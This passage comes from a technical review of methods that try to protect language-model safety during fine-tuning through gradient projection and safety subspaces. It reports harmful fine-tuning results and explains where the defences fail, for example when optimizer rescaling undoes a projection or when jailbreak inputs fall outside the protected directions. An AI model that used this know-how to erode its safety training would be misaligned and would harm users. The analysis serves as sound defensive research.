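If Δ is the single column (3, 4) and the subspace contains only the first coordinate, the ratio is 9/25, or 36%. In the experiments, the ratio grew in proportion to the number of directions kept. It was about the same for useful and harmful updates, and about the same for the leading alignment directions as for random ones.

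However, the part of an update along the leading directions had more effect than an equally large part along random ones. The table shows Ponkshe and colleagues' results when they kept a quarter of the directions, using the subspace from the aligned and base models. "Mathematics" is accuracy on GSM8K after useful fine-tuning. "Harm" is the average score, from 1 to 5, that GPT-4o-mini gave to answers to harmful prompts after harmful fine-tuning.

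| Model | Measure | Before fine-tuning | Random quarter | Leading quarter | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mathematics | 47% | 50% | 53% | 61% |
| | Harm | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | Mathematics | 61% | 63% | 64% | 72% |
| | Harm | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.71 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Mathematics | 74% | 75% | 74% | 81% |
| | Harm | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Mathematics | 13% | 17% | 21% | 36% |
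| | Harm | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2 7B | Mathematics | 20% | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| | Harm | 1.74 | 1.91 | 2.34 | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions strengthen useful and harmful learning alike, so they reflect general learning and not safety. The two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the other three, the leading directions added clearly more harm than random ones but changed mathematics scores by only a point. For Llama-2, the leading quarter accounted for 36% of the rise in harm, compared with 10% for a random quarter. This is hard to reconcile with Safe LoRA, which keeps the component along the alignment directions on the assumption that it is safe.

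To test whether projection can remove harm, the researchers fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. Mathematics accuracy and harm both fell as they removed more of the leading alignment directions. Compared with removing random directions, accuracy fell faster, but harm fell at about the same rate.

The random control helps gauge the size of these effects, because removing a random half of the directions is equivalent to keeping the other half. In Llama-2, the mixed data raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and harm from 1.74 to 3.08. With a random half of the update, accuracy was 25% and harm was 2.15. This kept half of the gain in accuracy but less than a third of the rise in harm, so removing part of an update at random can look like a selective defence. The pattern was reversed in Llama-3.2 1B, where a random half kept 38% of the gain in accuracy and 49%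 of the rise in harm.

Ponkshe and colleagues got similar results when they projected single layers and when they used DPO for the safety training. In two Qwen models, projection hardly changed MMLU scores or refusals of harmless prompts, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the findings. The evidence from the models they safety-tuned themselves is weaker because the tuning had little effect. It lowered the Llama-2 base model's harm score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74.

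### Comparing the updates with one another

A safety subspace could still exist somewhere other than in the leading alignment directions. If it did, one would expect alignment and harmful fine-tuning to change the same directions, since they push safety in opposite ways. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues defined a second measure, Mode Subspace Overlap (MSO). For each of two updates, they take the fewest leading output directions that account for a chosen share of its squared size. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are those directions, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers, then

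MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The measure is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one subspace contains the other. In a space of d dimensions, two random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For example, if the two updates each have one leading direction, (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), their overlap is 0.6², or 0.36, which is only slightly above the 0.33 expected by chance in three dimensions.

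Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance predicts, but alignment and harmful fine-tuning were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. Useful and harmful fine-tuning generally overlapped most, but in the safety-tuned models the closest pair was useful fine-tuning and safety tuning. Some of this pattern may come from how the updates were produced rather than from their content. The useful and harmful updates started from the same weights and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from a developer's much longer training run.

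The measure also considers only output directions. Suppose a useful update changes a layer's response to the input (1, 0), a harmful update changes its response to (0, 1), and both change the output in the same direction. Their MSO is 1, but a projector on the inputs would separate them perfectly. The weight experiments are therefore stronger evidence against Safe LoRA, which projects outputs, than against GuardSpace, which projects inputs.

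### Do harmful prompts produce distinct activations?

The activation experiment comes closer to testing GuardSpace's assumption. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts, from BeaverTails and ToxiGen, through each model. They recorded every layer's activations at the last generated token and computed the MSO between the activations from different datasets. Activations from harmful and mathematics prompts overlapped more than chance predicts. In some models, a harmful set overlapped more with mathematics than with the other harmful set. The result held after fine-tuning on useful or mixed data, and when harmless prompts from a refusal dataset replaced the mathematics prompts.

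This shows that the strongest activation directions for harmful prompts are not unique to them, but the model may still represent harmful and harmless prompts differently. Suppose the first coordinate of the activations varies between −10 and 10 for both kinds of prompt, while the second is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Both sets then have the same leading direction, but the second coordinate separates them without error. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) looks for this kind of separating direction by building its safety subspace mainly from the difference between average harmful and harmless activations.

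Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find single directions that switch refusals on or off in a given model. They dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and that a developer can edit or protect it without affecting other skills. They attribute this claim to Safe LoRA and SaLoRA.

### Safety adapters and the model's main directions

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion about safety training with LoRA. They fine-tuned three models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, without general data. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

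| Training | Attack success rate, WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.30% | 54.48 | 45.8 |
| All weights | 0.05% | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.45% | 53.49 | 45.6 |

The LoRA adapter made the model almost as safe as full fine-tuning did, with almost no loss of knowledge or mathematical ability. Mou and colleagues attribute the collapse in MMLU scores after full fine-tuning partly to refusals of harmless questions. LoRA doesn't always preserve skills this well. In the OGPSA experiments, it left Qwen with a lower score than full fine-tuning did on IFEval, a test Mou and colleagues did not use.

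Mou and colleagues explain their result by comparing each update with the weights it modifies. For every weight matrix, they decompose both the original weights W₀ and the update Δ and take the eight leading input directions of each. The similarity score is the largest dot product between a direction from W₀ and a direction from Δ. The five highest scores in each model were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They argue that the LoRA adapter barely interferes with the model's existing computation because it responds to different inputs.

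They give no random baseline, but one is easy to estimate. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Llama-3.1-8B has 192 adaptable matrices with 4,096-dimensional inputs, which gives about 12,000 dot products, and the largest would be about 0.06 by chance. A score below 0.1 is therefore not much higher than chance. The low score may also partly reflect how LoRA works. An adapter BA responds only to input directions spanned by the rows of A, which start out random. If training hardly rotates those rows, the adapter will be nearly orthogonal to the main directions whatever it learns.

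That can't be the whole explanation, because adapters trained on 4,000 coding or finance examples had higher similarity scores and damaged general skills more. Safety training seems to disturb the main directions less than coding or finance training does.

Avoiding eight directions is also much weaker than avoiding the model's capabilities. The argument that the two transformations don't interfere requires W₀ to have almost no effect on the inputs the adapter responds to. But if W₀ has full rank, it acts on all 4,096 input directions, and the adapter avoids only the eight strongest. Ordinary text can have components along the others, and the adapter will change the model's response to them.

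### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Both findings can be true, because the studies make different comparisons. Mou and colleagues compare a safety update with the original weights. Ponkshe and colleagues compare updates with one another to test whether the directions of a safety update are specific to safety. Suppose a layer's original weights act mainly on the first of three coordinates, and both safety training and mathematics training change its response to the second. The safety update is orthogonal to the layer's main direction, which is consistent with what Mou and colleagues found, but it shares its direction with the mathematics update, so projection couldn't remove one without the other.

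Ponkshe and colleagues changed all the weights and compared output directions, while Mou and colleagues found low similarity only with LoRA and compared input directions. Their results also apply to different uses of projection. Low overlap with the original weights is encouraging for a developer who wants to add safety to a capable model, but it doesn't help a company filter the harm out of a customer's later update.

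Capability training can also produce updates that have low overlap with the main directions. In *GCPO*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two models by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and tool use. On average, 93.8% of the squared size of each update in one model, and 97.7% in the other, lay outside the main directions on both the input and output sides. The overlap also depends on the training method. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning with checkable answers avoids the weights that contribute most to the main directions, while supervised fine-tuning targets them.

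It is less clear that avoiding the main directions protects a model's skills. Yang, Xu and colleagues took one update and varied how much of it overlapped with those directions, keeping its total length fixed. More overlap lowered accuracy on the tool-use task, and adding a component in the main directions did more damage than adding one in random directions. These results support the mechanism that Mou and colleagues propose.

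Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA training on ordinary tasks added strong new directions to the weights, nearly orthogonal to all of the original ones. They call these intruder dimensions. In a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, they shrank the strongest intruder dimension in each weight matrix to 30% of its size. This undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. So an update can be nearly orthogonal to the original directions and still cause forgetting.

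### Is partial separation enough?

Projection can work without a perfectly separate safety subspace. Mou and colleagues argue that approximate orthogonality is enough to keep interference small. SafeGrad requires even less separation, because the conflicting component it removes is only a small part of the task gradient. But it recomputes its gradients at every step, and OGPSA worked poorly when it computed its directions only once. Methods that fix their directions in advance, such as Safe LoRA, need the separation to persist.

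*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found partial separation by zeroing individual weights. The researchers estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers, then excluded weights that also matter for ordinary instructions. Zeroing only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. The models mostly kept their general skills, although instruction following declined the most and they refused more harmless requests.

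Orgad and colleagues treat separability as a trade-off curve that shows how much harm can be removed for a given loss of skill. Aligned models had better curves than their base versions. The same method couldn't remove factual knowledge as selectively, so it doesn't produce this result for every target. A set of weights is also a linear subspace, with one axis per weight. This subspace need not line up with the leading directions of any update, so Ponkshe and colleagues could easily have missed it.

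The result gives projection only limited support. Orgad and colleagues isolated weights that help produce harmful text, whereas most projection methods try to protect refusals. Fine-tuning on harmful examples also largely restored the model's ability to give harmful answers, and projection methods are meant to withstand fine-tuning.

A fixed safety region should also be roughly the same whichever prompts a developer uses to find it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, checked this by applying published methods to ten safety datasets. They measured overlap as the number of weights or neurons selected with all ten datasets, divided by the number selected with at least one. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap was 0.29 for a method that scores individual weights and selects the top 1%. It fell to 0.18 after they excluded weights that also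 mattered for ordinary requests. For a method that selects whole neurons, the same kind of exclusion reduced the overlap from 0.62 to 0.16.

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region, though they don't deny that the methods can work in particular settings. The overlap figures are still far above chance. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have practically no weight in common, so 0.18 suggests a shared core of weights, with the rest of each selection depending on the data. That would be enough for partial protection, but a developer using one reference dataset couldn't be sure of finding every weight worth protecting.

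Two studies of activations also suggest partial separation. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) examines steering vectors, which developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A vector for sycophancy raised the average attack success rate by 10.6 points. Removing a safety-damaging direction learned from other vectors cut the increase to 4.7 points and preserved the intended effect. Removing a direction fitted to the sycophancy vector itself brought the rate below its original level. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) finds a consistently negative cosine between reasoning and safety directions, meaning that they conflict slightly but systematically.

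Protecting a few directions may not prevent harmful fine-tuning, even if they are well chosen. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that harmful training succeeded consistently even when limited to a single random input direction in each adapter. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) accepts that safety and general learning are entangled in the original weights, and rewrites the weights in a different form to separate the two more clearly before fine-tuning.

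## Why can a projected update still damage what it was meant to protect?

Projection can fail even when a developer has chosen the right directions to protect, because a dot product measures only the first-order effect of an update. If P is the protected loss, p its gradient and Δ the update, a more accurate approximation is

P(θ + Δ) ≈ P(θ) + p · Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Projection sets p · Δ to zero but does not constrain ½ΔᵀHΔ, which grows with the square of the update's length.

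### When the protected gradient is zero

Suppose the protected loss is L = ½(100x² + y²), where x and y are the only weights. Its gradient is (100x, y), which is zero at the minimum, (0, 0). Every update is orthogonal to a zero gradient, so projection removes nothing. Yet a step of 0.1 from the minimum along x raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while the same step along y raises it by only 0.005.

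Close to the minimum, projection can even block the wrong direction. At (0, 0.01), the gradient is (0, 0.01), so unconditional projection removes all movement along y, which would be fairly safe, and allows any movement along x.

SafeGrad's KL loss starts at a minimum of this kind, so SafeGrad's first step is unprotected. If that step moves x to 0.1, the gradient becomes (10, 0), and SafeGrad can block further movement along x. It also adds the safety gradient to each step, which pushes x back towards zero. Recomputing the gradient therefore limits the damage but doesn't prevent the first step from causing some.

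In continual learning, networks usually train on each task until they are near a minimum, so this is the normal case. *Local vs Global continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a network reached a minimum on every earlier task and has forgotten nothing. To second order, the next update then causes forgetting only through the curvature term, with H averaged over the old tasks. To avoid forgetting, the update must lie in the null space of that average Hessian, where the old losses are flat. Such directions may be plentiful, since most of a trained network's Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) uses the same approximation to explain why networks forget less when they start a new task from a flat minimum.

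Gradient projection relies on an approximation of the old loss that holds only near the old weights. When Lanzillotta and colleagues moved the solutions to different tasks further apart, methods that relied on this approximation performed poorly. Replay doesn't have this weakness, because it recomputes the old loss from stored examples at the current weights.

### Protecting outputs and measuring curvature

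OGD avoids the zero-gradient problem by protecting the network's outputs. Suppose the loss above comes from two outputs, 10x and y, which should both be zero. At the minimum both errors are zero, so the loss gradient is zero. But the output gradients are still (10, 0) and (0, 1), so protecting the first output blocks movement along x.

The output gradients also determine the curvature of L. Multiplying each one by itself, as a column times a row, and adding the results gives the Hessian of L, which has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An update orthogonal to both output gradients therefore lies in the Hessian's null space. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that OGD satisfies their condition for avoiding forgetting under the quadratic approximation. OGD still needs small steps, and Farajtabar and colleagues found that it worked less well with large learning rates.

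However, OGD rescales its stored directions to treat them equally, although a step along x does 100 times as much damage here as a step along y. Curvature-aware methods take that difference into account, usually with the Fisher information matrix F. This matrix averages the products of log-probability gradients with themselves, and for a small update v,

KL divergence between the old and new predictions ≈ ½vᵀFv

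*ONG* (2025) explains that updates in directions of large Fisher curvature change the model's predictions a lot, while updates in flat directions barely change them.

*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Garg, Kolhe and colleagues, 2026) proposes FOPNG, which uses F in the projection. OGD requires aᵀv = 0 for every stored gradient a, whereas FOPNG aims for aᵀFv = 0. To save memory, FOPNG keeps only the diagonal of F, so it ignores interactions between weights.

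The formula they derive doesn't always achieve this aim. It uses one Fisher matrix for the old tasks and another for the new task. Suppose the old matrix is the identity, the new matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, the stored gradient is (1, 1) and the new gradient is (0, 1). Before its final rescaling, the formula gives the update (−0.67, 0.17). The dot product of this update with the stored gradient is −0.5, not zero.

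*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested FOPNG on a language model with 256 million weights, trained on eight kinds of text in turn. Forgetting, measured as the average decline from the best earlier result, was 10.3 with FOPNG and 12.6 with no protection. Four other projection rules scored between 10.4 and 10.8, so using curvature added little benefit. Replay with a buffer of 0.5% of the old data scored 9.8.

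### When a harmless direction becomes harmful

Curvature in the new task's loss can cause a different failure, in which training starts in a harmless direction and then turns. Suppose the protected loss is 50x² and the new task's loss is xy − y. At (0, 0), the task gradient is (0, −1), so training at first moves only along y and appears safe. But the gradient's x component equals y, so it grows as y does. After a short training time t (the step size times the number of steps), y is about t and x is about −t²/2. The protected loss is then about 12.5t⁴, so doubling the training time makes it about 16 times as large.

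*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proves that, early in training, damage to safety grows at least this fast if the task's curvature pushes the weights towards safety-sensitive directions strongly enough. It concludes that null-space projection and gradient filtering are insufficient because they address only the start of training.

That conclusion is too broad, because the proof is about training without projection. In the example, removing the x component from the update at every step keeps x at zero. A fixed projector can fail only if the sensitive directions change or if some of them were not included in it.

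The experiments in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* compare the total weight change after fine-tuning with the safety-sensitive directions of the original model. They don't measure the curvature effect, because that would take too much computation for large models. With full fine-tuning, greater overlap generally went with more harmful answers, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship between the two.

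Guo and colleagues provide evidence that sensitivity changes during training. They measured the Fisher curvature of safety behaviour and found that safety training had lowered it. Fine-tuning on harmless data then raised it again, mainly in the late layers' MLP modules, which process each token separately. A projector built before fine-tuning might therefore protect too little in those modules.

### What Adam does to a projected gradient

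Language-model training usually uses Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, which gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps.

This division can undo a projection. In the running example, the projected safety gradient is (1.5, 1.5) and the capability gradient is (−1, 1), so their dot product is zero. If Adam divides the two coordinates by 1 and 3, the update direction becomes (1.5, 0.5). Its dot product with the capability gradient is −1, so descending along it with learning rate η raises the capability loss by η. The unprojected gradient, (2, 1), raised the loss by the same amount under plain gradient descent.

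Wang, Su and Ma (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-8B in *Bilinear Optimization Divergence*. They trained a LoRA adapter on one text-classification task and then on another. During the second task, they froze the adapter's output-side matrix and projected the input-side matrix's gradient away from up to 20 input directions per layer. After 625 steps, the part of the weight change along those directions still had 15.3% of the length of the whole change. With 4,096 inputs per layer, the figure for a random change would be about 7% at most. When they also projected the actual weight change after every step, the figure fell to 0.005%.

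*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that a reinforcement-learning agent showed severe forgetting of earlier games when Adam was applied to projected gradients. Earlier projection methods had used plain gradient descent, so their experiments could not reveal the problem.

The remedy is to project after Adam has rescaled the gradient. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced Adam-NSCL, which gives Adam the unprojected gradient and then projects the resulting step. In the running example, Adam turns (2, 1) into about (2, 0.33), which is then projected to (1.17, 1.17). The final step leaves the capability loss unchanged to first order and lowers the safety loss by 3.5η.

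But projecting after Adam no longer guarantees that a small step won't raise the new task's loss. Suppose the only permitted direction is (1, 1), the task gradient is (2, −1), and Adam divides its coordinates by 4 and 1. Adam proposes (0.5, −1), which projection turns into (−0.25, −0.25). Subtracting this vector times the learning rate η from the weights raises the task loss by 0.25η. Wang, Li and colleagues prove only that the projected step never opposes the one Adam proposed, which doesn't rule this out. In their experiments, the new tasks' training losses did fall.

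### Partial projection, momentum and weight decay

Some methods shrink the gradient's component along a protected direction instead of removing it, and Adam can cancel the reduction. Suppose a method halves the gradient for one protected weight at every step. Adam divides its average of the gradients by the square root of its average of the squared gradients. Both quantities halve, so the step stays the same length. Hu, Yu and colleagues predicted that Adam would double the effective learning rate in this case and measured a factor of 2.14. Their calculation is exact only when the protected direction corresponds to a single weight.

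They corrected this by using the reduced gradient for Adam's first average and the original gradient for the second. On the eight kinds of text, forgetting fell from 11.0 to 9.1. But when the gradient directions of successive tasks overlapped strongly, the corrected method scored 14.1, worse than the 13.2 with no protection. Its score improved to 9.4 only after they also weakened the projection whenever the overlap was high. With an optimizer that doesn't divide by past gradients, their change still reduced forgetting by 0.9, so Adam's division can't be the whole explanation.

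Hu, Yu and colleagues also list Adam-NSCL among the methods that project the gradient before passing it to Adam, but the original 2021 algorithm projects Adam's output. Their poor results for Adam-NSCL may therefore be weak evidence about how well the original algorithm works.

Adam's first average, called momentum, can undo the projection only when the protected directions change. If every gradient is orthogonal to a fixed direction, their average is too. But each time OGPSA refreshes its directions, the average still contains gradients projected against the old directions, which may not be orthogonal to the new ones. With the usual setting, Adam keeps 90% of the average at each step, so about 35% of the old average remains after ten steps.

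Projecting the gradient does not affect weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If weight decay multiplies a weight matrix by 0.999, the layer's outputs on the reference data shrink by the same factor. Wang, Su and Ma therefore project the complete change in the weights after each step, which removes the harmful part of the rescaling, momentum and decay together.

### Why LoRA needs a different constraint

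Projecting the complete change is enough for an ordinary weight matrix, but not for a LoRA adapter in which both matrices are trainable. Let A₀ and B₀ be the two matrices before training on the new task, and ΔA and ΔB the changes to them. The change in their product is

(B₀ + ΔB)(A₀ + ΔA) − B₀A₀ = B₀ΔA + ΔB A₀ + ΔB ΔA

Suppose the columns of V are the protected input directions and projection ensures that ΔA V = 0. The terms in the weight change that contain ΔA then have no effect on those inputs, but ΔB A₀ still can. For example, suppose A₀ = (1, 0), B₀ = 1, and the protected input is (1, 0). The change ΔA = (0, 0.5) is orthogonal to that input. But if B also rises by 0.2, the product BA goes from (1, 0) to (1.2, 0.6), and the protected output rises from 1 to 1.2.

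Projecting both LoRA factors doesn't solve the problem. Even if ΔA avoids the protected inputs and ΔB avoids the protected outputs, the term ΔB A₀ can still change the response to protected inputs, and B₀ΔA can still change the protected outputs. *Gradient Projection For Continual Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2024) applies projection to LoRA's separate factors.

*Latent-LoRA* (2026) points out that tasks can also interfere when each has its own adapter, even if the adapters' input-side matrices are orthogonal to one another. If one adapter responds to the input (1, 0) and the other to (0, 1), the input (1, 1) activates both, and they may change the same output.

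Methods based on loss gradients can avoid this problem. If a developer computes each objective's gradient over all the entries of A and B, treated as one long vector, a step orthogonal to the protected objective's gradient preserves the protected loss to first order. The problem arises when a method constrains A or B separately on the assumption that the constraint will carry over to their product.

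Wang, Su and Ma tested two solutions. For an adapter that already contains an earlier task, they freeze B, which leaves only the B₀ΔA term, and project every change to A. For a new adapter, B starts at zero, so they can remove the protected directions from A's starting values without affecting the model. Projecting every later change to A then keeps AV at zero, so BAV is zero whatever B becomes. The table shows how much of the weight change lay along the protected directions at the end of the second task.

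| Adapter and constraint | Length along protected directions, relative to the whole change |
|---|---|
| Existing adapter, A's gradient projected | 19.12% |
| Same, with A's actual change projected | 16.44% |
| Same, with A's actual change projected and B frozen | 0.005% |
| New adapter, penalty for overlap with earlier adapters | 7.72% |
| New adapter, A's starting values and changes projected | 0.002% |

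They then trained on four classification tasks in turn. For the existing adapter, projecting the change in A and freezing B together reduced average forgetting from 2.50 to 0.91 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and from 9.79 to 1.17 points in Mistral-7B.

Meeting the constraint more exactly didn't always help. With new adapters in Qwen3-8B and one fixed task order, forgetting was 2.74 points with the overlap penalty alone. Projecting the starting values and gradients of the adapter matrix A reduced it to 0.36. Also projecting the update after Adam gave 0.46, which is no better given the variation between runs. The protected directions came from at most 128 token inputs per layer for each task, so satisfying the constraint perfectly may not preserve the task.

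GuardSpace's projector is part of the adapter, so GuardSpace can use any optimizer and still meet the same condition as the new-adapter method. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) also builds the constraint into the form of the update.

### What each constraint guarantees

The table compares the constraints as they apply to the final weight change, after any rescaling by the optimizer.

| Constraint on the update | What it preserves | When it holds |
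|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal to a loss gradient | Loss on the reference batch | Small steps from the weights where the gradient was computed |
| Orthogonal to output gradients | Chosen outputs on stored examples | Small steps from those weights |
| In the null space of the loss's Hessian at a minimum | Loss on the reference data, to second order | Steps small enough to ignore higher-order terms |
| ΔK = 0 in every trained linear layer, with everything else frozen | All the network's outputs on the reference inputs | Steps of any size |

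For the gradient constraints, smaller steps help only if the method also recomputes the gradients. If the directions are fixed at the start, the error depends on how far the weights have moved in total, regardless of the number of steps.

Wang, Li and colleagues prove that the null-space guarantee extends from single layers to the whole network. This holds because each layer still passes the same values to the next, and attention and other operations without trainable weights compute the same results from the same values.

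Training any parameter that the projection doesn't cover can undo the protection. A bias, for instance, is a number that a layer adds to its output for every input, so a developer must either freeze it or treat it as a weight on a constant input of 1. Wang, Li and colleagues also trained normalisation parameters, which the projection doesn't cover, and used a penalty to limit changes to them.

In practice, ΔK is only close to zero, because developers have to treat small eigenvalues as zero. Wang, Li and colleagues tested the effect of this on 25 image-recognition tasks, setting the threshold for "small" in each layer as a multiple of that layer's smallest eigenvalue. As they raised the multiple from 10 to 50, the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks rose from 6.05 to 11.57 percentage points.

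These guarantees don't cover inputs unlike the reference data. Suppose every reference input to a layer is a multiple of (1, 1), and training changes the layer's weights by (0.3, −0.3). The outputs for the reference inputs stay the same, but the output for (1, 0.9) changes by 0.03 and the output for (1, 0) changes by 0.3. Later layers then receive altered inputs and may amplify the difference.

Wang, Li and colleagues built their projectors from all the training images for the earlier tasks. On a sequence of ten tasks, they tracked training loss for the first three and found that it stayed nearly constant, but accuracy on new images from earlier tasks still fell by an average of 1.6 points. NSPO and GuardSpace protect far broader behaviour using about 1,000 and 520 examples, respectively. Attackers also write jailbreak prompts to look unlike ordinary harmful requests, so the inputs those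 prompts produce may lie largely outside the protected directions.

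## How much of the measured retention is due to projection?

Projection's guarantees don't extend to inputs unlike the reference data, so the case for it depends on benchmark scores. But a model trained with projection may retain a skill or a refusal for other reasons. A projection method may also add a loss term, use extra data, make the updates smaller or use more computation, and any of these could reduce the damage from training even without projection.

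### Controls for other explanations

Six comparisons would help to separate the effect of projection from these other changes:

- Training on the same losses without projection tests whether the added loss or data is enough.
- A fixed weight on the protected loss, tuned as carefully as the projection method, tests whether that loss only needed more influence.
- Projection with a random subspace of equal rank tests whether the choice of directions matters.
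- Shrinking the unprojected update to the same length tests whether any smaller change would do as well.
- Replay with the same computing budget tests whether the extra computation would be better spent on old data.
- A KL penalty at several strengths tests whether staying close to the original model's predictions is enough.

The table lists the most relevant comparisons for five of the methods.

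| Method | Same training without projection | Other relevant comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| OGPSA | Yes | One replay mixture, weight averaging, outdated directions |
| NSPO | Yes | KL penalty at one strength |
| SafeGrad | No (SafeInstr uses a different safety loss and gives it less weight) | Several weights on the safety loss, but only with surgery |
| Safe LoRA | Yes | Replay of ten safety examples |
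| GuardSpace | Yes | Replay of safety examples |

GuardSpace's ablation is one of the cleanest, because it removes the projector but keeps the adapter's rank and starting values. The OGPSA, NSPO and SafeGrad papers don't test a random subspace or an unprojected update shrunk to the same length.

A random subspace would be a poor control for OGPSA, since removing two random directions out of 8 billion would barely change a gradient. Outdated directions are a better control because they have the same rank and come from the same reference data. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues computed the directions only once for a DPO run, Qwen scored 1.50 on SimpleQA, compared with 1.57 without projection and 3.35 with regular refreshes. So at least on that test, the benefit depends on which directions are removed.

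NSPO needs the random control more, because its projector can remove many directions from every layer's gradient. Ponkshe and colleagues showed with random subspaces that discarding an arbitrary part of an update can look like a selective defence. NSPO's scores also hardly changed with the threshold or the type of reference text, as one might expect if the exact directions mattered little.

### Weak baselines and noisy scores

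A projection method can also look better than it is if the alternatives are badly tuned. Niu and colleagues trained Llama with DPO on safety labels, which lowered its GSM8K score from 75.44 to 62.55 and its MMLU score from 63.79 to 57.78. NSPO preserved both scores almost completely. They report using a β of 0.001 for DPO, while Sun, Zhang and colleagues used 0.2. β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point, so a larger value might have preserved more capability, perhaps with less gain in safety.

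One baseline in the OGPSA experiments was STAIR, a safety-training method that used 20,000 mixed examples. It lowered Qwen's IFEval score from 64.33 to 26.99, while ordinary SFT, with no protection for capabilities, lowered it only to 57.30. Outperforming STAIR is therefore weak evidence for the value of projection.

The replay baseline used more computation than OGPSA, but this doesn't show how replay would perform with an equal amount. Replaying 10,000 general examples added 136 minutes to SFT, whereas OGPSA added 67. If training time grows in proportion to the data, about 4,900 examples could be replayed in those 67 minutes. That smaller mixture might have preserved less skill, but it would also have diluted the safety data less. Sun, Zhang and colleagues list stronger baselines with matched computation as future work.

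Random variation makes small differences hard to interpret. Niu and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs, but these seem to understate the variation. For Qwen on SORRY-Bench, they report an attack success rate of 19.54% with NSPO and a standard deviation of 0.01 points, but runs with nearly the same settings in their ablations had rates of 21.82%, 22.95% and 23.86%. The original model's rate was 41.88%, so NSPO clearly improved safety, but a gap of two or three points between two versions of NSPO may be due to chance.

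Yi and colleagues support their explanation of SafeGrad with a plot of the cosine between the task and safety gradients during training. With 25% harmful data, the cosine stays negative before projection and is zero afterwards. This confirms that the gradients conflict and that the projection works as designed. But projection makes the cosine zero by definition, so the plot can't show how much harm the removed component would have done.

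### Would a tuned loss weight do as well?

Two 2022 studies of multi-task learning, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* by Kurin and colleagues and a separate paper by Xin and colleagues, found that adding up the task losses, with careful tuning, works about as well as gradient surgery. In Quinton and Rey's later experiment with image classifiers, the plain average of the gradients also matched the performance of their own projection rule.

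A theorem by Hu and colleagues helps explain why the two approaches can perform alike. Suppose a developer combines the gradients of several objectives using nonnegative weights, then replaces the result with the closest update that conflicts with none of them. Hu and colleagues prove that the new update is also a combination of those gradients with nonnegative weights, and that its weights add up to at least as much as the original ones.

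In the running example, training on safety alone gives the safety and capability gradients weights of 1 and 0. Projection changes these to 1 and 0.5, so the total rises from 1 to 1.5. A control with the same ratio but weights that add up to 1 would take steps two thirds as long. A fair comparison therefore has to tune the learning rate along with the loss weight.

The theorem covers the kind of correction that SafeGrad and SAVeR² use, so a tuned weighted sum is the most direct control for them. It doesn't cover OGPSA, whose unconditional projection can give the general skills a negative weight, or NSPO, which restricts each layer's weight changes instead of reweighting losses. A weighted sum could still match their scores, but it would have to do so through different updates.

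The best argument for projection is that the weight it gives safety adapts to the data. A fine-tuning provider doesn't know how many of a customer's examples are harmful, so a fixed safety weight that works at a harmful ratio of 5% may be too low at 25%. SafeInstr became much less safe as the harmful ratio rose, but its safety weight was low to begin with. A better test would use SafeGrad's KL loss without projection, with the same higher safety weight at every harmful ratio.

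SAVeR²'s ablation comes closer to this test because it kept the reasoning data and removed only the gradient correction. Repeating the comparison with several weights on the reasoning loss would show whether a fixed weight could match the correction's gain on MATH-500.

### Measuring safety at the point of best accuracy

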